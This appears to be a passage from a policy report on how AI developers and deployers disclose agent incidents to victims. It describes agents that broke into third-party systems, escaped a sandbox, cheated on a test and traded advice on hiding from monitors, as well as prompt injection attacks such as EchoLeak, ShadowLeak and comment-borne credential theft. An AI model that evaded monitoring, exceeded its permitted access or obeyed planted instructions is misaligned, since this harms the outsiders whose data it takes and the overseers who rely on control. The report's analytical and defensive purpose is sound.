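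OpenAI said it had treated the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning that a model had failed to follow its developers' intentions, and the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts the distinction as real, since only the intrusion had security consequences for a third party. The distinction is a sensible way to decide which team should investigate but a poor way to decide whom to tell, because the moderators had thousands of posts to clean up however OpenAI classified the episode.

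Within days, outside researchers had linked what seemed to be OpenAI's agents to at least 12 more websites, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. The agents had collected access keys that people had left exposed online, then used them to query an FBI site for public crime statistics. One person's key ended up in a publicly readable log at Vanderbilt University. The owner would have had no reason to look there, and so needed a warning to know to replace the key.

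OpenAI said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo. It then published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Before the framework was published, Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that a voluntary framework has limits. The wiki episode supports his view. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said it had refused to answer.

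Google also made its case public after journalists asked about it. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* lists a test in May in which Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, and dates Google's public disclosure to September. The entry doesn't give the date on which Google told the three companies. That date matters more than the date of public disclosure, since a company could reasonably notify its victims at once and let them decide whether to publicize the incident. The tracker also lists a case in which an OpenAI agent took non-public files from an Australian government statistics site and notification took 84 days. Both entries are brief summaries by a security vendor and carry less weight than a company's own report.

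### The UK AI Security Institute and WorkOS

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own incident report. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*, agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, starting on 26 July. Many were attempts to trick real software developers into accepting malicious code. The Institute contained the activity, found no resulting harm and went public on 4 August, nine days after the first action. This shows that an operator can investigate and publish within two weeks, though it is weak evidence of what companies would do because the Institute has no product to sell.

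WorkOS, which sells software infrastructure to developers, notified customers of a breach of its systems before it knew the cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026), an intruder first reached an internal sales tool on 25 October and copied customer records in bulk on 30 October. An employee noticed the unusual activity that day. WorkOS began notifying customers on 2 November and warned them about phishing.

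After that notice, a security researcher contacted WorkOS and took responsibility. The intruder was an AI agent that had strayed from the researcher's test. The researcher supplied timestamps and details of the agent's requests, which WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched against WorkOS's logs. WorkOS published the cause on 6 November.

The news changed the customers' position considerably, because the researcher had reportedly deleted the data and shared it with nobody, though this rests largely on the researcher's word. WorkOS was still right to notify customers before it knew this, because they would have needed those four days if a criminal had held their details. The early notice may also have prompted the researcher to come forward.

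| Case | First known activity | Affected party learned the cause | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by the operator |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April for the earliest | 27 July for two, later for the third | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | By 9 September | 9 September |
| OpenAI and the wiki | By June | Unclear | 4 September by outsiders, 5 September by the operator |
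| Google | May | Unclear | September, after press inquiries |
| UK AI Security Institute | 26 July | Unclear | 4 August |
| WorkOS | 25 October | Between 2 and 6 November | 2 November, with the cause on 6 November |

### Three American laws and their four categories

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the three laws define the term identically. It has four categories:

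- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law sets the bar at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

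The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, so only the category on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine each of its conditions. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions to cheat on a test, which looks deceptive, but they may have just used every means available, and the facts public in July didn't show whether they had tried to hide it. The condition about testing is easier to meet, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability and had not planned for an attack on a real company.

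The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because stealing credentials is far from causing mass casualties. A regulator could find somewhat more support in OpenAI's later technical report, which describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and the abilities they showed as "a critical shift in the security landscape". But a developer's lawyers could plausibly argue that a new hacking ability is not the same as a higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena still seem right that the laws arguably don't apply.

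The evidence of deception is stronger in the wiki episode, because its agents traded advice on hiding from human monitors. But the episode would still fail, because it's hard to find a catastrophic risk in posts on a dormant website.

Even when an incident must be reported, the report would not necessarily contain much information. Arnold and Llerena say it must include little more than a date and a brief summary. In California the report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to notify the company whose systems its model broke into.

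### Article 73 and the European code for general-purpose models

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or an infrastructure disruption.

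These duties have little practical effect yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for most uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face intrusion anyway, because an agent in an internal hacking test isn't a high-risk system on the European market.

Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Nolan gives the time limits as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents, but these come from a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. The Act itself requires reports only "without undue delay". The code also sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, which fits the Hugging Face case best. OpenAI signed the code, so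 counting from 20 July, it would have had until 25 July. The Act mainly regulates models placed on the market, which complicates the case because the research model behind most of the intrusion was never meant for release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a second OpenAI model, also took part.

The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but would not say when, so European officials may have known about the incident before the public did. A confidential report like this can inform a regulator without informing the people who run the affected website.

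### Wider triggers and the replies to them

Arnold and Llerena object that the American laws require a developer to know too much before it has to report. The developer must judge whether its model was deceptive and how much the risk of catastrophe has risen, although reporting is largely meant to help find that out. They would instead require a report when an event is likely to change what governments or the public understand about the risks. That would include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as cyberattacks, and failures of safety or security measures, whether or not they cause harm. They also want more reporting on models that companies use only internally, which are often the most capable and may run with fewer safeguards. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly qualify under these criteria, and the wiki episode probably would too.

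One objection to reporting requirements is that writing long reports takes engineers away from the emergency. Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a simple notice first and the details later, and would allow periodic reports for less urgent events. They suggest that a slower timetable may be acceptable for incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion. That is reasonable for reports meant to help a legislature learn from incidents, but Hugging Face needed to know the same day who held its credentials, so warnings to victims need a shorter deadline than reports to the government.

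Companies also worry about confidentiality, since a report may reveal trade secrets or unrepaired weaknesses. Arnold and Llerena propose clear rules on secrecy and would allow companies to combine and anonymise their reports. A regulator could use the combined figures to see how often agents enter outside systems, but an organisation couldn't learn from them that it was a victim. The same proposal would let governments warn vulnerable companies, which they can do only if the reports identify those companies.

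The most serious worry is that a strict duty to report incidents will give companies less incentive to look for them. Anthropic could have left its 141,006 test runs unread, and two of its victims would have remained unaware. A less conscientious competitor might leave its own runs unread to avoid having to report, just as breach deadlines can reward a deployer for keeping poor logs. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by assessing less. Somebody would then have to check that the assessments were thorough, since even a willing company can miss an incident, as Anthropic did in its first search.

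There is also some evidence that disclosure makes other companies look harder for incidents. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had gone public, and Anthropic's post encouraged other developers to do the same. One company's reaction isn't enough to predict what the whole industry would do under a legal duty, but it suggests that publishing an incident can help the victims of other companies' incidents.

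### What applies to exploited agents

Victims of an exploited agent are usually worse off than Hugging Face was. Once OpenAI had identified its agents, it could at least explain that no criminal had sent them. The WorkOS researcher could delete the stolen records. The travel company cannot tell Ana that no criminal was involved, and it cannot delete the stolen copy of her passport scan, because the person who planted the instructions has it and intends to use it.

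The AI incident laws fit her case even less well than they fit Hugging Face's. The three American laws bind developers of frontier models, and the travel company isn't one. Even if the developer of the underlying model had to report instead, the case involved no injury and no deception of that developer, since the agent followed a stranger's instructions. The takeovers of Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant fall outside the four categories for the same reasons. In Europe, Article 73 wouldn't normally cover her agent either, and the code for general-purpose models applies to the model's provider, not the company that deployed it.

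Making the duty depend on the cause would also delay notification. An operator that finds its agent has been reading a stranger's files may need weeks to establish whether an attacker planted instructions or the agent misjudged its task. In either case, the stranger will first ask what the agent took or changed, and when. Hugging Face and WorkOS both gave their users useful advice without knowing the cause. A duty that began when an agent entered or altered someone else's system without permission would cover both runaway and exploited agents, though it would need a threshold to exclude trivial cases such as a single stray edit to a public wiki.

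To meet such a duty, the operator would still have to find the victim. Anthropic was trying to reach one organisation three days after notifying the others. The travel company would find Ana's colleagues more easily, because the agent emailed them and their addresses should still be in her sent folder, unless the agent deleted those messages too.

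## What incident registries and vendor advisories record and omit

To learn how often outsiders turn agents against people, researchers have to rely on registries of public incidents and on advisories in which vendors describe flaws in their own products, because a few well-reported cases can't show this. The Agent Incident Registry is the most detailed collection for agents and covers events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026.

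### Building the Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidate records by searching 17 source channels, including older incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, press reports and court records. A curator compared identifiers, quotations, dates and titles and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each had to be supported by a web page the team could fetch and a word-for-word quotation establishing the event. The team set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support.

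The quotation proves that somebody made a claim, but some details of the claim may be wrong. One curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second person checked all 487 records with those labels in view. Because people tend to agree with an answer they can already see, the paper gives no statistic for agreement between independent coders.

Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they declare as a conflict of interest. The company could gain from making agents look dangerous. The paper mainly argues against using the counts to measure risk, which goes against that interest, but the same team chose what to include. The team had planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running in September.

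### Why 38% is not a failure rate

Whether a record involves real harm depends almost entirely on how the event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All records | 487 | 184 |

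Researchers' disclosures and demonstrations make up 285 of the records, and only five of those involved harm. One of the five appears to be the Cline case, since its entry describes someone using an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version.

The total of 184 comes to 38%, but that share depends on how many harmless demonstrations researchers publish. If they had published another 100, it would have dropped to 31% without any agent becoming safer. If they had published nothing, it would have been 89%. The share therefore doesn't measure the chance that a deployed agent will hurt someone. Calculating a real failure rate would require knowing how many agents were running and how often they ran, and no public source has those numbers.

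A single prolific researcher can shift the registry's statistics. Johann Rehberger published new agent flaws almost daily in August 2025, and Willison lists several of them in *The Summer of Johann*. Rehberger's website, Embrace the Red, is the registry's largest source. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved harm. The site supplied 75 of the 336, none of which involved harm, and excluding them raises the share to 31%.

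The data on autonomy could mislead readers in the same way. Among those 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. However, most of the assistant records describe flaws that researchers found, while more than half of the autonomous ones describe attacks or accidents. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the share involving harm ranged only from 34% to 45%. This check is rough because some of the underlying groups contain only one or two records.

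The registry also gives every event the same weight, so the Drift thefts, which potentially reached more than 700 organisations, would count as one record, as would a single deleted database. Financial losses were too poorly documented to analyse. The paper describes a field for how the vendor fixed the problem but none for whether anyone told the victims, so it can't be used to compare how quickly deployers notified people.

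### The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

The AI Incident Database is one of two older collections that cover AI of all kinds. People submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors group them into incidents. The database accepts alleged harms and near misses. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the database. Of the 5,866 submissions behind them, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom sent in whatever they happened to read.

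The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automated. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, but they warn that articles about the same event can be recorded as separate events if they are published more than four days apart. Coverage of the Instagram takeovers continued for weeks, so the monitor could easily have counted them several times.

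The monitor's labels also don't clearly separate a flaw from its use. In August 2026 Microsoft patched a flaw in its Copilot assistant that the security company Varonis had found. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* classes it as an incident because the flaw was "actively demonstrated". The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* attributes "realized harm" to flaws that Capsule Security discovered. Neither entry names a victim, and AI wrote the reasoning in both. Under the OECD's definitions, these look like hazards, and Kumar and colleagues would probably code them as demonstrated. Two entries don't show how common the problem is, but anyone using the monitor to count victims would have to check each entry.

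Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Risks Count?* that the AI Incident Database lists the hackers in a Meta case, apparently the Instagram takeovers, as "deployers" alongside Meta. Deployers often have a duty to notify people, so a researcher who used that field to study compliance would count the attackers among those with that duty.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend on the press. The OECD titled its own analysis of the monitor's data *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*. *From Incidents to Insights*, a 2025 analysis of the AI Incident Database, found that editors receive only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, and almost all of those reports are in English. Journalists also favour surprising stories, so they are less likely to cover something as ordinary as a fake hotel deposit. *Underwriting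 the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that reporters may lose interest in agents' failures as agents become ordinary, while a burst of public attention to AI can push the count up. It suspects that underreporting is much the larger effect, but does not measure it.

Companies' reports to investors do little to fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues combined the two databases with a third and checked 1,901 incidents against filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported only 33 of them, or 1.7%. They may still have told victims about the rest, since a company can write to every affected customer without mentioning it to shareholders. The filings cover what a reasonable investor would consider important, and Ana's passport scan probably wouldn't qualify. The study also leaves out companies that don't file with the Commission, such as OpenAI, which the databases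 link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

Vendors know more about their products than journalists do, so their advisories could in principle fill some of these gaps. Aim Security's 2025 demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak, shows what a vendor can publish about a hosted agent.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and gave it a CVE with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores rate how damaging an attack could be, regardless of whether one has happened.

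Microsoft reported that it knew of no attack on customers, but the value of that assurance depends on what its logs recorded and how far back it searched. The case still shows that a vendor can issue a CVE for prompt injection in a hosted service, even when customers have nothing to install and nobody has found a victim.

The ShadowLeak attack worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's web address. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and an employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged the fix in September. There is no evidence of a public campaign against real victims. But a customer who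 wanted to check would have had to ask OpenAI, because the customer's own records might not show the theft.

### Coding agents without a CVE

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan described an attack on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. An outsider could write a comment or title on a public software project that made the project's agent reveal the owner's secret keys. Guan developed the work with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account, including the companies' replies.

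Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and paid a $100 bounty. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", blocked the command used in the attack and added security advice to its documentation. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. After Guan sent more evidence, GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation". Google paid $1,337. Guan later said in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that Google had added protective instructions to the agent's prompt without reducing what the agent could do.

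None of the three companies assigned a CVE or published an advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic received its report in October 2025, about six months before Guan told the public. The Next Web attributes the silence partly to a "grey zone", because prompt injection comes from how models behave and vendors can only partly prevent it. That explains why a company might hesitate to call it a bug. It does less to explain why a flaw with a severity score of 9.4 got no CVE, since Microsoft had already issued one for EchoLeak.

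The Anthropic and Google tools also run inside customers' own projects, often at a version the customer has chosen. A customer who stays on an old version doesn't get the fix, and security scanners that look for CVEs won't flag that version. Cline's bug-sorting bot, set up in December 2025, had the same general weakness. An advisory that autumn might have made its developers more careful, though they could just as easily have ignored a warning about a different product.

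Guan and Anthropic disagreed again in May 2026, this time over a flaw in the barrier that limits which websites Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can contact. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Guan complained that Anthropic had fixed the flaw without issuing a CVE or mentioning it in the release notes. Anthropic replied that it had found the flaw itself and published the fix in a public code repository on 27 March, a week before Guan's report. Both accounts may well be accurate. Specialists can see from a public code change what a company repaired, but few customers would read it or realise that they had been exposed.

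An earlier flaw in the same barrier did get a CVE, but Anthropic attached the CVE to an underlying software library. Guan objected that most Claude Code users had never heard of the library and that affected teams "had no way to know the sandbox was effectively off". In February 2026, however, Anthropic published an advisory for another weakness in Claude Code, which OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) records.

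### For and against a quiet fix

When a vendor has already fixed a hosted agent, an advisory gives customers nothing to install and may help future attackers. Frequent notices about flaws that nobody exploited might also lead people to ignore important notices.

These arguments are strongest when the developer has searched complete logs covering the whole period of exposure and found no sign of an attack. Customers then lose little if the developer stays quiet, although they have to trust its search.

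The arguments for fixing a flaw quietly are much weaker when the customer holds the evidence. A software team can check its project for suspicious comments and replace its keys, but only if it knows that it should and which weeks to examine. In a case like ShadowLeak, the customer may have no evidence at all, so after a quiet fix only the developer can discover a victim. The developer then has to search for proof that its own product harmed someone, and nobody outside knows there is anything to search for. An advisory can leave out the exact wording of an attack, so the worry about copycats doesn't require silence.

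Vendors that fix flaws without issuing advisories also distort the registries. Kumar and colleagues could include only published flaws, so a vendor that issues advisories raises its own count, while a competitor that doesn't looks safer. The competitor's flaws appear only if the researchers who found them go public, as Guan did.

### Incidents that nobody noticed or reported

Mengesha and colleagues list six steps that an incident must pass before it enters a public database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it has to survive. That record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. As a hypothetical example, if half of the incidents that reached each step passed it, one in 64 would enter the database. Ana's case could easily fail at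 the first step, because the agent deleted the confirmation email. If she noticed the deposit, she might blame a dishonest hotel rather than the agent.

For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a lower bound on harm. They also concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to tell whether AI-related cyberattacks were becoming more harmful relative to their use. Attackers don't declare what they attempt, and failed attacks go unreported.

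Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many incidents two lists have both missed. They estimate the total by multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the number of entries in common. If one list had 100 incidents, another had 80, and 40 were on both, the estimated total would be 200, with 60 on neither list. This works only if the lists are independent and every incident has some chance of appearing on each. Incident databases often draw on the same news reports, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Kumar and colleagues rule out using their own duplicates this way because their channels overlap and were not sampled at random.

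No such formula can account for an incident that had no chance of appearing on any list. Two of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's agents had entered had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic searched its test records in July 2026. No journalist or volunteer could have submitted those cases to a database, because the only known evidence was in Anthropic's files.

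## Statistical studies, surveys and experiments on whether disclosure helps

Researchers have tried to measure whether telling victims helps under older disclosure practices. The most thorough work is on breach notification in the United States, where states passed their laws at different times, so economists could compare states with and without them. There is less evidence on software flaws and product recalls. No experiment on notices about exploited AI agents appears to have been published.

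### Identity theft before and after a breach law

California's breach disclosure law took effect in 2003, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used this staggered adoption to compare states that had a law with states that didn't have one yet. Its data were the identity theft complaints that residents of each state sent to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) between 2002 and 2009, grouped by half-year.

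*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) gives a simple example of this kind of comparison. After Colorado passed a law, its complaints fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people, while complaints in New Mexico, which had no law, rose from 83 to 87.5. Adding Colorado's fall of 3.5 to New Mexico's rise of 4.5 gives an estimate that the law prevented 8 complaints per 100,000. This estimate is valid only if Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's trend.

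Romanosky and colleagues did this for all 50 states at once and adjusted for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. In their manuscript, they estimated that a breach law reduced identity theft by 5.7%, with a plausible range of 1.7% to 9.8%. The estimate in the published article was 6.1%. When they used complaints per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the manuscript's estimate dropped to about 4% and was only marginally significant.

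The researchers measured all reported identity theft, including cases that began with a stolen wallet or stolen mail, which a breach law can't prevent. A 6% fall in the total could therefore mean a considerably larger fall in the part that breaches cause. Press coverage of a new law may also hide some of the benefit by prompting more victims to complain. The researchers counted newspaper mentions of identity theft to check for this, and their result held.

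The researchers couldn't tell why identity theft fell. People who received notification letters might have protected themselves, or companies might have improved their security to avoid having to send any.

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, extended the period to 2019. They also found less identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but no significant change over the full 15 years. They did not find that the laws reduced the number of breaches or records exposed.

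Their result on breaches is hard to interpret, because a breach law makes companies report breaches they would previously have kept quiet. If real breaches fell while reporting rose, the number of reported breaches might not change. Romanosky and colleagues avoided using breach counts for this reason. The identity theft result doesn't have that problem and is a good reason to doubt that the 6% lasted.

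Another weakness of all comparisons between states is that they can understate a law's benefits. A company with customers in every state may adopt one policy for all of them as soon as California requires it, so people in New Mexico could benefit before their own state passes a law. Every state has had a law since 2018, so there is no longer an untreated group to compare with.

### Which parts of the laws seem to matter

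Kesari compared individual provisions by building an artificial comparison state for each state that adopted one. Each comparison state was a weighted mix of states without the provision, and its complaints had followed the same path as the adopting state's before adoption.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft complaints |
|---|---|
| A state's first breach notification law | −5.55% |
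| Covers encrypted data if the thief also has the key | −11.46% |
| Company must notify a state regulator | −9.58% |
| Time limit for notifying consumers | −9.32% |
| Company must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| Consumers may sue | −3.40% |
| No exemption for breaches that the company considers low-risk | +4.91% |

These figures are less precise than they look. Complaints to the FTC cover only a fraction of identity theft, and some state agencies forward more of their complaints than others. The artificial states matched the real ones worst for time limits, so the 9.32% is among the less reliable results in the table. Most of those limits were also 45, 60 or 90 days, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of a 72-hour rule.

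An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, which Kesari discusses, found the opposite for three provisions. Time limits, encryption rules and exemptions for low-risk breaches were each associated with more identity theft. The two studies covered different years and used different methods, but both found less identity theft where companies had to notify regulators and credit agencies, which makes that finding more credible than the rest.

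Kesari suggests that regulators and credit agencies have more expertise and resources than ordinary consumers. A credit agency can watch for suspicious applications without waiting for anyone to read a letter. But the study can't show that this explains its results.

If both of Kesari's findings are right, companies should report widely to regulators and more selectively to the public. The GDPR already works roughly that way, but the Digital Omnibus would cut back reporting to regulators, which has the strongest American evidence behind it. That evidence comes from American identity theft complaints, though, so it isn't enough to decide how European regulators should spend their time.

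### Sales after a breach

Legislators hoped that the fear of losing customers would make companies more careful. In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals had been stealing card numbers from Home Depot, the largest American home improvement chain. They had taken 56 million over several months.

Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for lost sales at 302 of a breached retailer's stores over the 20 weeks around the announcement. The breach affected every store, so they had no unaffected stores for comparison. They reasoned that angry customers could only switch if a rival was close by, so they compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that didn't. They found no evidence that the stores near a Lowe's lost revenue.

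That finding is weaker than it sounds because the sales figures are so uncertain that, by a rough calculation, a 15% fall could have gone undetected. The count of store visits is more precise and makes a fall in visits of much more than 5% unlikely. The design would also miss customers who bought less everywhere, and the data covered only debit card purchases that went through one bank.

Ablon, Heaton and colleagues (2016) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults for *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*. Only 11% of those who had received a breach notice stopped dealing with the company.

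In at least some cases, companies have also paid much less than their breaches cost other people. In *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026) combined a record of major breaches with six waves of a national crime survey that included 41,091 identity theft victims. They counted victims' lost money and time, and the medical costs of distress. Even their low estimate of the harm was 5 times the settlement for the 2009 breach at Heartland, a payment processor, and 16 times the settlement for Target's 2013 breach. For Equifax's 2017 breach, their estimates ranged from $264 million to $1.72 billion, a range that includes the settlement's $700 million cap.

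These estimates depend on filling many gaps in the data. The survey ran only every few years, so Alkarmi and colleagues interpolated the months in between, and the breach records often lacked the number of people affected. Tracing a particular fraud to a particular breach is nearly impossible because the survey is anonymous and companies rarely track what happens to the people they notify.

Customers would have even less opportunity to punish a deployer than they had to punish Home Depot. Ana might leave the travel company if she found out what its agent had done, but her sister and her colleagues were never its customers, so they can't leave.

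### How breach letters read

Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019), in *You ‘Might’ Be Affected*, examined 161 breach notices that companies sent to American consumers in the first half of 2018. They drew the notices at random from Maryland's public database, and nearly all were mailed letters.

97% of the letters were difficult or fairly difficult to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. The typical letter had 1,575 words, which would take an average reader more than six minutes to read. It recommended eight different protective measures and gave little help in choosing between them. A credit freeze, which stops criminals from opening new accounts in someone's name, is among the more effective measures, but 73% of the letters did not mention it until an appendix.

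In 70% of the letters, the company used words such as "may" or "potentially" instead of saying plainly whether the breach affected the recipient. In 40%, it wrote that it had no evidence of misuse. Sometimes a company doesn't know, and then hedging is honest, but only 14% of the letters clearly stated that the recipient's data had been exposed.

About 94% of the letters listed the types of data involved, which Maryland law requires, but only 64% gave the date of the breach, which is not required. Meta also left the breach date out of its letter to Nebraska about the Instagram takeovers. The gap suggests that companies include what the law requires and treat the rest as optional, although letters from one state aren't enough to prove it.

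A study of letters can't show what readers did after reading them. Zou and colleagues think difficult wording discourages people from acting. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Who learns of a breach

People are often unaware that a breach has exposed their data. In *"Now I'm a bit angry"*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021) looked up which known breaches had exposed the email addresses of 413 people, then showed each person up to three of the breaches that affected them. At the time of the study, participants were unaware of 74% of the breaches they were shown. Some may have received a notice and forgotten it, so companies may have sent more notices than this figure suggests.

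In *What breach?*, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020) studied the web browsing of 303 volunteers and found that only 16% visited a page about any of six widely publicised security incidents. Browsing records don't show what people learned from television or conversation, and people who volunteer to have their browsing recorded may be unusual. Still, if a company relies on a public announcement, most of the people affected will probably miss it.

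In the RAND survey by Ablon and colleagues, 26% of adults remembered receiving a breach notice in the previous 12 months. In a later government survey, about 12% of people aged 16 or older had received one, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *BJS Releases Data Breach Notifications and Identity Theft, 2021*.

In the same survey, 24% of identity theft victims had heard of a breach involving their data, compared with 11% of other people (NCJA, *Bureau of Justice Statistics releases identity theft data*). A breach can lead to both a notice and a theft, so this difference is not evidence that notices cause harm. About three-quarters of the victims had heard of no breach that year. Some of them lost their details in other ways, so no breach notice could have warned them.

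### What people do after a notice

In the RAND survey, 62% of people who had received a notice reported accepting free credit monitoring, a service that alerts them to new activity in their name. Company records show lower uptake. Romanosky and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of 163,000 people used the monitoring offered after a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint. Zou and colleagues note that fewer than 1% had frozen their credit ten days after Equifax announced its breach.

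These numbers measure different actions at different companies, and a freeze takes more effort than accepting a free service. But people tend to describe themselves favorably in surveys, so the low figures from records deserve more weight.

*Encouraging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (Zou, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,386 people whose passwords had leaked in real breaches. An experiment can separate the effect of a notice's wording from the kind of person who receives it. Every participant learned of the breach and was advised to change the password. Some also read about what could happen if they didn't, some got instructions for changing it, and some got both.

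An earlier version, *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (2024), reports that the description of the danger alone made people 1.48 times more likely to say they would change the password. They were more likely to actually change it only when they also got the instructions. Both effects were small. People who had reused the password elsewhere were more likely to intend to change it, while those who were already careful about security were more likely to change it.

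This is the most direct test of a breach notice so far, because it used real passwords and tracked what people did. But the control group also learned of the breach, so the experiment can't show how much better a notice is than telling people nothing. Changing a password is also one of the easiest remedies. If many people don't do it after clear instructions, a company can hardly assume that they will search a month of sent mail for messages their agent wrote.

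### Disclosure deadlines and warnings about software flaws

Publishing a software flaw seems to make the vendor fix it sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and another public list of flaws. At any given moment, vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix for a public flaw as for one that was still secret. Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster.

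The researchers didn't choose at random which flaws to publish, so flaws that became public early may differ from the rest. They also studied software that customers had to update themselves. With a hosted agent, disclosure matters more as a way to make the developer look for victims, and nobody has measured whether it has that effect.

Publication does some harm, which Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) tried to measure by recording attacks on decoy computers. When a vendor released a fix for a flaw that hadn't been public, attacks on that flaw jumped and then gradually declined. Attackers can study a fix to find out what was wrong. This is less of a danger with a hosted agent, unless a reworded version of the attacker's instruction still gets past the fix.

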